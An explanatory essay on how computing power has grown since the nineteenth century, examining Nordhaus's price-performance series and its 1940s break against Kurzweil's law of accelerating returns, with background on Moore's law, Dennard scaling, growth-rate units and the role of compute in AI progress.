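# The long-run growth of computing power and its part in AI progress

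## What computing power is and how its growth is measured

Computing power is the rate at which a machine carries out standard operations, such as additions and multiplications. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist Nordhaus (2007) found that gains in computing power since 1945 far exceed those in any other good or service on record. Two questions about this growth are in dispute. The first is whether computing was a revolution of its own, distinct from the industrial revolutions of steam and electricity, or a continuation of technical change already under way. The second is how much progress in artificial intelligence (AI) comes from more computing power rather than from better algorithms and more data.

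In both disputes, people often cite figures for different quantities as if they were the same one.

### Four quantities

Nordhaus defines computer power as the number of times per second that a machine can perform a given bundle of computations. A computing power of one is the speed of a person who, working by hand, adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in eighty. Engineers can time computations directly, whereas most measures of output start from sales in dollars and need a price index. The bundle has to change as machines do, from addition for early calculators to a mix that includes fluid dynamics and image recognition for a personal computer of 2000. The choice of bundle can matter a good deal over short periods. For the same thirty computers over eleven months, performance per dollar improved by 38 percent a year on one commercial test and 24 percent on another,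 and Nordhaus found no one who could explain the difference.

Four quantities go by the name of "computing power" or "compute" in the literature.

The speed of the best machine is the number of operations per second that the fastest existing computer can perform. On the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which Nordhaus uses, it rose from 59.7 billion arithmetic operations per second in June 1993 to 280,600 billion in November 2006. IBM's Blue Gene/L, which topped the list in 2006, had 131,072 processors, so this measure depends on how many processors a buyer can afford to connect as well as on how fast each one is.

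Price-performance is the computing power that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. A fast machine can have poor price-performance. IBM's stock supercomputer of 2002, at a list price of $50 million, cost about 34 times as much per unit of speed as a Dell personal computer of 2004.

Installed capacity is the combined computing power of all machines in use. Nordhaus estimates that installed capacity in the United States was about 0.001 of his pencil-and-paper units per hour of work in 1900, about one by the middle of the century and about a trillion in 2005.

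Compute is the total number of operations performed for one job, such as training an AI model. Computing power is a rate, so multiplying it by the running time gives the compute.

Suppose a laboratory owns ten identical computers, each capable of 10¹² operations per second. In the first year it runs its largest job on one of them for ten days, about 8.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. In the second year it runs its largest job on all ten for a hundred days. Compute per job has grown a hundredfold, yet nobody has built a faster computer, the price of a computer has not moved, and the laboratory has bought nothing. If the maker then halves its price, price-performance doubles while the other three quantities stand still. (The example does hide one awkward convention. Had the laboratory wired its ten computers closely together, a ranking might list them as one machine, ten times as fast.)

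### Operations, instructions and number formats

An instruction is a single order to a processor. The older unit of speed, millions of instructions per second (MIPS), follows from the frequency of the processor's internal clock and the number of clock ticks, or cycles, that an instruction takes:

MIPS = clock rate / (cycles per instruction × 10⁶)

A processor that runs at 100 million clock ticks a second and takes two ticks per instruction executes 50 million instructions per second (MIPS). A higher MIPS figure does not necessarily mean that a job finishes sooner, because processors have different sets of instructions. Nordhaus notes that some have 200 to 400 kinds of instruction and others only 30 to 50. A processor with fewer kinds may need several instructions to do what another does in one.

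The usual unit in AI is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. Writers use "flops" both for a number of operations and for operations per second, so readers have to work out which from context. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP on hardware that sustains 10¹⁸ FLOP per second takes 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

FLOPs also differ in the precision of the numbers they use. The 64-bit format common in scientific work keeps about sixteen significant decimal digits, while an 8-bit format has at most 256 distinct values and keeps roughly one digit. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers needs far less circuitry than multiplying two 64-bit numbers and moves an eighth of the data, so a chip designed for it can do many more such multiplications each second. Much of the arithmetic in AI works at this lower precision, but a climate simulation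 run at 8 bits may give meaningless results. A series that begins with 64-bit operations and ends with 8-bit ones therefore overstates the growth in computing power for climate simulation, though perhaps not for AI.

Nordhaus meets the same problem with older machines, whose "words" (the groups of bits that a processor handles as a unit) ran from 16 bits to 64. When he compares addition times he holds the word length constant. One of the formulas he uses, which the roboticist Hans Moravec devised, instead gives credit for length:

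computing power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

The numerator is roughly the information in one operation, and the denominator is the average time an operation takes, with additions counting seven times as much as multiplications. For a machine whose memory term is 20, the numerator is 6 + 20 + 32 = 58 with a 64-bit word and 6 + 20 + 4 = 30 with an 8-bit word. At equal speed, the 8-bit machine scores a little over half as much. This is one possible way to convert between formats, but no single conversion suits every job.

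### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Moore's law, the best-known statement about progress in computing, concerns the number of components on a chip. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors, the tiny electrical switches from which engineers build processors and memories. The original article, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), starts from cost. Putting more components on one chip spreads the cost of silicon and packaging over more of them, but past some point defects ruin too many chips and the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had roughly doubled every year, and Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, expected it to continue at that rate for ten more years, reaching 65,000 in 1975. According to the Computer History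 Museum's page *1965*, he drew his line through only five points, from 1959 to 1964.

Ten years later, the yearly doubling had roughly held, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, separated the growth into its causes. (This time he plotted the most complex chips on the market, a slightly different quantity from the cheapest size.) The number of components per chip had grown about 65,000-fold between 1959 and 1975. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to better circuit and device design, mainly designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. He thought further design improvements could add at most another factor of four, so he expected the pace to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. Many later accounts, including Nordhaus's, give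 the revised figure as 18 months, but Moore wrote two years.

Dennard scaling is a set of rules for what happens to a transistor when a designer shrinks it. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, divide every dimension and every voltage by the same factor κ and multiply the concentration of added impurities in the silicon by κ. The rest follows step by step:

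- The current through the transistor falls by κ, and so does its capacitance, the charge it must take up per volt to switch.
- The switching delay, which is voltage times capacitance divided by current, falls by κ.
- The power each circuit draws, voltage times current, falls by κ².
- The area of the circuit also falls by κ², so the power per unit of area does not change.

Dennard and his colleagues at IBM checked the rules by building transistors at two scales, differing by a factor of κ = 5. The measured curves of the two were very similar once the axes were rescaled. However, when the voltage drops below the level that turns a transistor on, the current falls at a rate that does not depend on the transistor's size. If designers keep lowering the voltages, the transistors therefore leak current when they are off.

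The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a report from the American science academies, gives 1.4 as the typical κ from one generation of chips to the next. That means about twice as many transistors in the same area, each about 1.4 times as fast, for the same power. Without scaling of this kind, the number of components could not have kept doubling for long, because the chips would have melted. This is why The Shape of Code's blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) calls the scaling rules necessary but not sufficient for Moore's law.

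Neither regularity is a law about performance. Doubling the number of transistors makes a program run faster only if designers find a use for them and the program suits the design. Nordhaus finds that from 1982 to 2001 computing power grew 18 percent a year faster than Moore's law would imply. The National Research Council estimates that single-microprocessor performance grew more than 50 percent a year for 16 years. Designers achieved this partly by raising clock rates faster than Dennard's rules alone allowed and partly by having a processor carry out several instructions at once. The extra speed required more power, which is part of the reason growth slowed in the early 2000s.

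### Reading a growth rate

Economists who study fast-growing series usually give a logarithmic growth rate, r, which is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the quantity. The quantity grows each year by a factor of eʳ and doubles every ln 2 / r years, where ln 2 is about 0.693. When growth is slow, the logarithmic rate is close to the ordinary one, so a logarithmic rate of 3 percent is an ordinary rate of 3.05 percent. The difference is much larger for computing. Nordhaus gives a logarithmic rate of 45 percent a year for the period since 1945, so computing power grew by a factor of e^0.45 ≈ 1.57 each year, an ordinary rate of 57 percent, and doubled every 0.693 / 0.45 ≈ 1.5 years.

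AI researchers often use base-10 logarithms instead, because a change of one then means a factor of ten, or one "order of magnitude". Dividing the natural rate by 2.303, the natural logarithm of 10, converts it to base 10. The same 45 percent becomes 0.195, and 10^0.195 is again 1.57.

| Pace | Natural logarithmic rate | Factor per year | Base-10 rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An economy growing at about 3% | 0.030 | 1.03 | 0.013 | 23 years |
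| Moore's law, 1975 form | 0.347 | 1.41 | 0.151 | 2 years |
| Computing since 1945 | 0.450 | 1.57 | 0.195 | 1.5 years |
| Moore's law, 1965 form | 0.693 | 2.00 | 0.301 | 1 year |

Growth in computing power per dollar can also be stated as a fall in price. If computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.57 a year, the price of a unit of computing power falls by 36 percent. The same year's change can therefore be reported as 45 percent (natural logarithm), 57 percent (ordinary percentage growth), 0.195 (base-10 logarithm) or a 36 percent fall in price. Someone who mistakes the logarithmic 45 percent for ordinary percentage growth and compounds it over sixty years gets a result that is too low by a factor of about 110.

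Nordhaus describes his growth rates as logarithmic, but the 87 percent a year he gives for the fastest supercomputers fits his start and end values only as an ordinary percentage. The logarithmic rate is about 63 percent. That is still higher than the growth in speed of the smaller machines in his data, but the gap is much smaller than it would be at 87 percent.

### Three tests of a revolution

Whether computing was a revolution depends on how "revolution" is defined, and participants in the debate rarely agree on a definition. They use at least three tests.

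The narrowest way to study the growth of computing power is to consider only how fast the technology improves and whether the pace changed sharply at some date. The natural measures for this are price-performance and the speed of the best machine.

A broader test is how widely people use the technology. Economists call a technology "general purpose" when it spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as steam and electricity did. Installed computing capacity and computers' share of firms' capital both help show how widely computing has spread.

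The most demanding test is whether the growth of total output changes. A technology can do very well on the first test and still have no visible effect on output growth because there is too little of it. Nordhaus reasons that, to a first approximation, improvement in one kind of capital helps the economy in proportion to its share of the total capital stock. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1 percent of the American capital stock in 1945 and 2.3 percent in 2000, so the same yearly improvement in computers would have added about 23 times as much in 2000 as in 1945.

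The output test also depends on timing. The economic historian David (1989) warned in *Computer And Dynamo* that linking the information revolution to productivity growth requires a suitably long time-frame, because an economy moves between technical regimes slowly and along a path that depends on its history. Finding no effect after a few decades could therefore mean either that the technology is minor or that its effects have yet to appear.

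People who see a break in the 1940s tend to cite how fast computing technology improved, while those who see continuity tend to cite output. Both sets of figures can be correct because they measure different things.

### Compute, algorithms and data

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers set these values through training, in which a computer processes examples and makes small changes to the values to reduce the network's errors. Progress in these systems has three inputs.

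- Compute is the number of operations spent, either once to produce the model (training compute) or each time someone runs the finished model (inference compute).
- Algorithms are the methods, including the layout of the network and the procedure that adjusts its values.
- Data are the examples from which the network learns.

In controlled experiments, researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that predict a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. Outside such experiments, the effects of these inputs are hard to separate. A better algorithm may reach the same performance with a tenth of the operations, which for the developer is much like having ten times the compute. Developers also tend to increase size, data and compute together, so one cannot tell which input was responsible from a new model's better performance alone.

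## The view that computing broke with earlier trends in the 1940s

The main evidence for a break in the 1940s is Nordhaus's series on the price of computing, which runs from clerks with pencils in 1850 to personal computers in 2006. He estimates that the real price of a calculation hardly changed until 1945 and then fell by about 45 percent a year (as a natural logarithmic rate). The claim is about price-performance, though he also gives a series for speed. Earlier studies of computer prices started with the machines of the 1950s, so they couldn't show whether such fast progress was new.

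Nordhaus wrote several versions of *The Progress of Computing*. In an early one, Nordhaus (2001) estimated that efficiency had improved by perhaps a factor of ten in the century before the Second World War, and that computer power had grown 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001. A revision, Nordhaus (2002), lists the figures for each machine, so readers can redo some of the calculations.

### One scale for clerks and computers

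No single group of tasks suits all 253 devices in the 2007 data set, so Nordhaus combines several measures into one index, in which hand calculation equals 1.

- Up to about 1944 he uses addition time. If a machine could not multiply, he assumes that its operator multiplied by repeated addition.
- From the 1940s to the 1970s he uses counts of instructions per second, Moravec's formula, and ratings from Knight (1966), in *Changes in Computer Performance*. Like Moravec, Knight gives a machine credit for memory and word length as well as speed.
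- From the 1980s he uses benchmark suites, which are fixed sets of programs that testers run on each machine. The main one for his later computers, SPEC, includes chess, word processing, crash simulation and quantum physics.

Joining two measures of computing power requires machines that have a score on both. If a computer scores 10 on the old measure and 2 on the new one, multiplying all the new scores by five puts them on the old scale. In the 2002 version, Nordhaus multiplied Knight's ratings by 22.74, an average ratio computed without outliers. Later machines are linked to the scale through the VAX 11-780, a Digital Equipment computer of the late 1970s that engineers by convention rate at exactly one million instructions per second. In the 2007 index, the VAX is about 150 million times as powerful as a person.

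The evidence for the slowest methods is thinner. In 1909 Burroughs, which made adding machines, found that a clerk took nine minutes to add a column of figures by hand and a minute and a half with its machine. The speed of the abacus is harder to estimate. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese champion added fifty numbers in 75 seconds on average, against 120 for the American army's best operator of an electric calculator. That would make an abacus about four and a half times as fast as pencil and paper. But the lowest grade of the Japanese licensing examination required a speed only about 10 percent above hand calculation, and Nordhaus plots this novice speed.

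Knight rated 225 general-purpose computers introduced between 1944 and 1963 by the standard operations they performed per second. Nordhaus summarises the formula in his 2002 version as

computing power ≈ 10⁶ × √{[(word length − 7) × memory] / (calculation time + input-output time)}

The 2007 article prints the formula without the square root. Quadrupling a machine's memory doubles its score with the root and quadruples it without. Neither version can be quite right, because with the root, a machine twice as fast at everything scores only 1.41 times as high, which is odd for a measure of speed. The error probably did not harm the series, since Nordhaus used estimates Knight had already published.

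Knight also found that operations per dollar grew by 81 percent a year for scientific work and 87 percent for commercial work between 1950 and 1962. Nordhaus finds slower growth for those years, about 55 percent a year. Both studies found very fast progress, but they share so much data that neither independently confirms the other.

### Moravec's formula on a personal computer

The series links many different measures of performance, so small errors could enter at each link. To check for this, Nordhaus used timings of simple arithmetic. His colleague Ray Fair had a 1.7 GHz Dell personal computer do 100 billion multiplications, which took 60 seconds, and 1 trillion additions, which took 315 seconds. Nordhaus put the times into Moravec's formula, which divides 6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2 by the average time per operation, weighting additions seven to one over multiplications.

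- An addition took the computer 3.15 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds and a multiplication 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the average is (7 × 3.15 + 6.0) / 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds.
- A person needs 7 seconds to add and 80 to multiply, so the average is (7 × 7 + 80) / 8, or about 16.1 seconds.
- Dividing the second by the first gives a ratio of about 4.6 × 10¹⁰.

The published result is 4.7 × 10¹¹, ten times the ratio of speeds. The chained index gives 4.1 × 10¹¹ for the same machine, and Nordhaus concludes from this close match that chaining introduced no obvious drift.

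If speed accounts for a factor of 4.6 × 10¹⁰, the memory and word-length terms in the numerator must account for the remaining factor of ten. Nordhaus does not publish this split, and calculating it from his figures gives a smaller factor. His 2002 list includes a 1.7 GHz Dell with 32-bit words and about 2³¹ bits of memory, so its numerator is 6 + 31 + 16 = 53. A person working with five-digit numbers has a word of 16.6 bits and, in the 2007 article, a memory of 3.32 bits (one decimal digit), so the person's numerator is 6 + 1.7 + 8.3 = 16. The ratio is 3.3, which brings the total to 1.5 × 10¹¹, a third of the published figure. For a ratio of ten, the person's numerator would have to be about 5, but the constant in the formula is already 6.

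The check is therefore less strict than it appears. The two versions of the index also disagree. A 1.7 GHz Dell is 75 billion times as powerful as a person in the 2002 version and 410 billion times in the 2007 version. The overall level of the index therefore seems uncertain by a factor of three to five. This uncertainty matters little for the argument about a break. At the post-war rate, computing power grows fivefold in less than four years, and an error of that size spread over sixty years would change the growth rate by under three percentage points.

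### From speed to cost

Nordhaus converts speed to price by dividing the yearly cost of owning and running a machine by the work it could do in a year. He counts 10 percent of the purchase price for interest and 10 percent for depreciation, adds operating costs, and assumes 2,000 hours of use a year.

cost per million operations = (0.20 × purchase price + yearly operating costs) / (7.2 million seconds × millions of operations per second)

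Suppose a personal computer costs $1,000 and performs 4.1 × 10¹¹ standard operations per second. Leaving out operating costs, it costs $200 a year, or about $0.000028 for each second of use. A million standard operations therefore cost about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ dollars, close to his published figure for 2006 of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹.

A person with a rating of 1 needs 278 hours for the same million operations. Nordhaus puts the cost at $458 in 2006 dollars, or about $1.65 an hour, which is a nineteenth-century clerk's wage. An adding machine speeds up the work but still needs a paid operator. That is probably why, in his data, the typical device of 1900–1939 was 18 times as fast as a person but only five times as cheap per operation.

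The assumptions are crude. A depreciation rate of 10 percent is low for a computer, which loses much of its value within a few years, and the 2002 version used 20 percent. A higher rate would raise the estimated post-war costs but would not much change how fast they fell. Nordhaus similarly argues that errors of 10 or 20 percent for a particular technology hardly matter beside improvements of this size.

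### The size and timing of the change

Between 1850 and 2006, by Nordhaus's count, computing speed rose by a factor of 2.05 trillion, or 18.3 percent a year in natural logarithms. Computing per inflation-adjusted dollar rose by a factor of 7.1 trillion, or 19.1 percent a year. Computing per hour's wages rose by a factor of 73 trillion, or 20.6 percent a year, because wages grew faster than prices. The article's totals are inconsistent, since its abstract gives a range of 1.7 to 76 trillion and its conclusion gives an improvement of about 2 trillion per inflation-adjusted dollar.

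Because an average over 156 years can't show a break, he fits a line to the logarithm of the real price, using 235 observations, and lets the slope change in 1945 and every ten years afterwards. The last two columns of the table convert his rates.

| Period | Fall in price per year (natural log) | Growth in computing per dollar (ordinary) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 0.6% | about 116 years |
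| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 110% | 0.9 years |
| After 1995 | 60.8% | 84% | 1.1 years |

Compounding these rates gives an improvement of less than a factor of two over the 95 years to 1945 and a factor of nearly three trillion over the next 61 years.

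The pre-war rate is imprecise, but none of the estimates is close to 45 percent. The standard error is 1.0 percentage point, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall in prices of 2.6 percent a year to a rise of 1.4 percent. In the 2002 version, Nordhaus estimates that prices rose 1.5 percent a year. A comparison of typical machines from successive periods shows prices falling 1 to 4 percent a year. Nordhaus thinks computing before the war probably progressed about as fast as the economy as a whole.

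Nordhaus describes progress in the 1970s as slow ("only 22 percent per year!"), but his regression gives that rate for 1975–1985. His comparison of typical machines puts the slowdown somewhat earlier, and he leaves both its timing and its cause open. The 1985 acceleration is more awkward for the view that 1945 was special, because the slope changed by 52.7 percentage points in 1985 and by only 44.5 in 1945. The case for treating 1945 as special rests on the fact that prices had barely moved for almost a century before it, whereas the 1985 acceleration followed a lull in a technology that had been improving quickly for forty years.

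### How firm is the date?

The ten-year intervals in the regression are Nordhaus's choice, so they cannot date the break. For that he uses a Chow test, which compares the fit of one trend line for the whole period with the fit of separate lines before and after a candidate year. Repeating the comparison for different years shows which split suits the data best. The most likely year is 1944, but neighbouring years fit almost as well and he cannot exclude them with much statistical confidence. (In 2002 he had placed the break at 1940.)

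This is not surprising, because the machines of the 1940s differed so much from one another. ENIAC, the electronic computer that the American army received in 1946, used vacuum tubes as switches. Bell Laboratories' Model V of 1947 used relays, which are switches with moving parts. By Nordhaus's figures in the 2002 version, the Model V was about 290 times as expensive per unit of computing as ENIAC, although it came a year later. Computing with Harvard's Mark I of 1944, another relay machine, was hardly cheaper than paying a clerk to do it by hand. The break seems to mark the arrival of electronic switching, at a time when slower machines were still coming into use.

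Nordhaus says he uses addition time as his yardstick until about 1944 and other measures after that, so the yardstick changes just when he finds the break. If the newer measures gave machines higher ratings, the change could produce an apparent jump. Addition speed alone is enough to answer this objection, because it can be compared across both periods. In the 2002 list, a Burroughs adding machine of 1905 did about 0.05 additions per second for each $1,000 of its price (in 1996 dollars). IBM's Type 601 of 1933 did about 0.03, ENIAC about 1.5, and the CDC 6600, a large scientific computer of 1964, about 100. These ratios leave out operators' wages and come from four machines chosen from nearly two hundred, but they follow the same pattern as the full series. Nordhaus also finds that his index grew at very nearly the same rate as addition speed from 1900 to 1978.

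Another weakness of the test is that it compares a single straight line with two, and a series that bends upward gradually would also fit two lines better than one. A significant result therefore rules out constant growth, but it does not by itself rule out a smooth acceleration like the one the inventor Ray Kurzweil has drawn through the whole century. The later rows of the table are better evidence against smooth acceleration, because the growth rate should then have kept rising after 1945, but it drifted down for forty years. The trend before 1940 depends almost entirely on a few old machines. Nordhaus and his assistant Eric Weese found performance data for 32 technologies from that period, but Nordhaus considers the figures for both performance and price reasonably reliable for only 12 of them. Published estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three.

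### The comparison with electricity

Slow progress followed by fast progress could be normal for a new technology once it becomes practical. Nordhaus answers this with a comparison to electricity, the usual example of a technology that transformed an economy. In the half-century after its introduction, the price of electricity fell by 6 percent a year relative to wages. In the six decades after the Second World War, the price of computer power fell by 47 percent a year relative to wages. Compounded over fifty years, the first rate makes a good about 20 times cheaper and the second about 16 billion times. (The 2002 version has 36 percent for computing, but that is an ordinary rate of decline and nearly the same pace.)

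The comparison somewhat understates the gains from electricity. Nordhaus measures computing by the work the machine does, whereas the price of electricity is the price of an input. People buy electricity for light and motion, and better bulbs and motors gave them more of both from the same amount of electricity. In the 2002 version, Nordhaus mentions his earlier study of lighting, in which the price of light itself moved very differently from an index built from the prices of candles, kerosene and electricity. A fairer measure of electricity would narrow the gap, but it is hard to see how better bulbs and motors could have added forty percentage points a year for half a century.

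### What the index leaves out

An ideal index would weight each task by its importance to users at the time. Nordhaus had almost no information on what people used computers for, and none of the benchmark suites weights its tasks by economic value. In one test for personal computers, for example, quantum physics counts as much as word processing. The index also leaves out software, networks, reliability and portability, all of which improved greatly.

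He nevertheless thinks that the changing mix of tasks makes his series understate the fall in the price of computing. To show this, he prices two fixed bundles of tasks. The price of the old bundle, which contains only additions, falls about as fast as in his series. The price of the new bundle, which contains the tasks of a modern computer, falls faster, because nobody in 1900 could have bought a crash simulation at any feasible price. The true fall should lie between the two, so it is at least as fast as the one he reports.

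This argument is convincing for the century as a whole, although people in 1900 had no demand for some modern computing tasks, such as crash simulations. It is weaker for the last years of the series. On WorldBench, a test built from everyday office programs, performance per dollar grew by 52 percent a year from 1992 to 2002, compared with 62 percent in Nordhaus's own index. In the 2002 version, Nordhaus doubts that the argument from the two bundles holds after 1990.

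Correcting another bias would strengthen Nordhaus's conclusion. He counts the whole price of a computer as the price of computing, though part of it pays for the disk, the case, the software and so on. In late 2005 an Intel processor cost $218, while the Dell computer built around it cost $809. If computing accounted for only a quarter of a computer's price in 2005 but all of it in 1965, the real fall in the price of computing over those forty years was 48 percent a year rather than 45.

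The extra equipment also helps explain why official statistics show computer prices falling much more slowly. The American government's index for computers and peripherals fell by 19 percent a year relative to general prices from 1969 to 2004, while his price of computing power fell by 51 percent a year over almost the same years. The official index tracks the machines' characteristics and components, whereas he tracks the tasks they perform. Which is right matters a good deal for measuring inflation, but less for whether there was a break, since even a fall of 19 percent a year is far faster than any he finds before 1945.

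### A break in one technology

Nordhaus gives strong evidence that the price of one service, standard calculation, began to fall at an unprecedented rate in the 1940s. His evidence does not show that the trend of the whole economy changed at the same time, and he does not claim that it did. He warns that the growth in computer power did not bring proportionate gains in welfare.

One reason is that people put cheap computing to less valuable uses. If a calculation costs a dollar, a firm will buy only those worth at least a dollar to it, but if the price falls to a millionth of a dollar, it will also buy calculations worth hardly more than that. Nordhaus thinks the value of the last calculation bought probably fell about as fast as its price, so a trillionfold increase in computing is worth far less than a trillion times as much. Because computers were also a small share of the capital stock,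 he concludes that their rapid improvement became important for the overall economy only late in the twentieth century, long after the break in his series.

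## The view that computing continues earlier technical change

Few people dispute that computing became cheaper very quickly after 1945, but two groups of writers deny that it was a revolution of its own. Ray Kurzweil and his followers think the price of calculation was already falling at an accelerating rate before anyone built an electronic computer. If they are right, the break that Nordhaus dates to about 1944 did not happen. Many economists and economic historians can accept that break, because they see it as a fact about one industry. They think computing is a technology like steam and electricity and changes the economy just as slowly.

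### One curve through five technologies

Kurzweil presented his "law of accelerating returns" in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted the price-performance of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, measured as the instructions per second that $1,000 buys, adjusted for inflation. He appears to count only the price of the machine, whereas Nordhaus also counts the operator's wages.

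The machines belong to five successive technologies: the electromechanical tabulators of the 1890 American census, the relay machines of wartime codebreakers, and computers built from vacuum tubes, then separate transistors, then integrated circuits, the only one of the five that Moore's law describes.

Steady growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but Kurzweil's points bend upward. By his reckoning, computing per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. He fitted this formula to the data:

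calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) / 100) − 11)

The curve gives values of 0.00001 for 1900, about 1 for 1950 and 2.5 billion for 2000. Its doubling time shrinks smoothly from about four years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000, with no break in the 1940s.

Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, drew a similar chart from 150 machines. He estimated that mechanical and electromechanical calculators made calculation a thousand times faster than manual methods between 1900 and 1940, and that speed rose another millionfold between 1940 and 1980. These figures imply a doubling every four years in the first period and every two years in the second. Nordhaus estimated that the typical machine of 1900–1939 was only 18 times as fast as a person, so the two sides disagree most about the decades before 1940.

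### The proposed cause

Kurzweil gives two reasons for the acceleration. Engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, and better computers speed up that work. And as computing becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into improving it.

His model has three quantities: V, the computing power that a dollar buys; W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers; and N, spending on computation. In modern notation it is

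V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂NV

Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to the amount of computing that people do. If spending is constant, V grows at a constant rate, which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending itself grows exponentially, so does the growth rate of V. Kurzweil calls this a double exponential. (The solution printed in the essay is a different function, in which the growth rate rises only in a straight line. The formula he fitted to the data has the right form.)

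The model explains the shape of the curve, but it implies an implausible level of early spending. It makes the growth rate of V proportional to spending, and in the fitted formula that rate rises 3.6-fold between 1900 and 2005, so spending should also have risen only 3.6-fold. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, puts the resources available for computation at about a trillion dollars a year. Spending in 1900 would then have been nearly $280 billion, which is absurdly high for a time when people computed with adding machines. A likelier explanation is that improvements became harder to find, so that vastly more money bought only somewhat faster growth.

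Other critics have made the same point about research in general. In *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet argues that scientific progress is linear even though the number of scientists and engineers grows exponentially. Crooked Timber's *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005) gives weather forecasting as an example of a problem where steady improvement takes exponentially more computation, and suggests that most problems may eventually become like this.

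Kurzweil also explains how growth continues when one technology gives way to another. In his account, each technology follows an S-curve, with slow growth at first, then fast growth, then a levelling off as engineers exhaust the method. By then a rival method is ready to replace it, so the successive S-curves add up to continuous growth. Kurzweil counts at least four such replacements in computing. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to follow.

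### Which machines, and from what date?

Kurzweil describes his 49 machines as "famous" and gives no rule for choosing them. With only a few dozen points covering a century, a different selection could change the slope, especially in the early decades. His defenders can also choose which machines to include. The LessWrong post *super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* extends the plot to 2023 by adding one graphics card, the AMD RX 7600, and finds the trend essentially unabated. At its launch price of $269, the card performs about 8 × 10¹³ operations per second per $1,000, less than a hundredth of the 2001 formula's value for 2023.

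Kurzweil's own later data show a similar gap. His formula predicted that $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023, roughly his estimate for a human brain. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) compares this forecast with the data in his latest book and finds a shortfall of two orders of magnitude. The shortfall is more serious than it looks, because two changes in what is measured should have helped the forecast. From 2000 onward, Kurzweil's projections assume a simpler kind of calculation, used in neural networks, which he reckons is at least a hundred times cheaper. His record-holder for 2023 is also a Google chip designed for the low-precision arithmetic of AI.

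*The Singularity Is Nearer* (Kurzweil 2024) reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, a doubling about every sixteen months. The 2001 formula implied a much larger gain of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023. Kurzweil's original law required the growth rate to keep rising, but his new graph shows what he calls "a roughly straight line". In *Turing's Prophecy*, he had also described the whole curve since 1890 as essentially straight.

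If growth sped up gradually over a century, there was no turning point, but if it was roughly steady from about 1940 and much slower before, as Kurzweil's own three-year doubling for 1910–1950 suggests, then something changed around that time. The 2024 graph cannot settle the matter because it begins in 1939 and leaves out the earlier decades needed for the comparison. Kurzweil explains that he wanted to compare only programmable machines, and adds that approximate figures for earlier devices take the trend back to at least the 1880s.

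Some support for acceleration comes from outside Kurzweil's data. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* uses a database of storage, bandwidth and calculation that in many cases goes back more than a hundred years, though many values are missing.

### A trend without a cause

Even if the curve is accurate, it may not be a law. In *The Pessimist*, Kling quotes the researcher Ilkka Tuomi, who complains that most discussions of Moore's law extend it far beyond the evidence. Kurzweil extends it even further, to technologies that existed before the integrated circuit and to ones that do not exist yet.

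The physicist Theodore Modis has made the most detailed case against this step. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, starts from the logistic equation, in which growth is proportional both to what a process has achieved and to what remains:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Early on, the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. The two differ by 15 percent only when the process has reached 13 percent of its ceiling, so decades of exponential growth are weak evidence of how much growth is left. Modis adds that a series of S-curves can itself form a larger S-curve. If so, a supply of new technologies does not guarantee endless growth.

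This is a sound reason for doubting long extrapolations, but Modis's own forecasts have done badly. Forecasting with an S-curve requires knowing where growth will level off, which is seldom clear from early data. He thought the number of transistors on a processor, then around three billion, might grow by less than a factor of eight before levelling off in the 2020s. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 has 80 billion, though it is a different kind of chip. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 percent for a time, but by the early 2020s about two-thirds of the world's population was online.

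Modis is more persuasive on Kurzweil's wider claim, that the pace of all technical progress doubles every decade. One of Kurzweil's main graphs uses historical milestones that Modis had collected for his own work. Modis admits that he supplied the dates for one of the source lists and that another consisted of his own guesses. People also remember recent events better than distant ones, so milestones would seem to cluster near the present even if the pace of change were constant.

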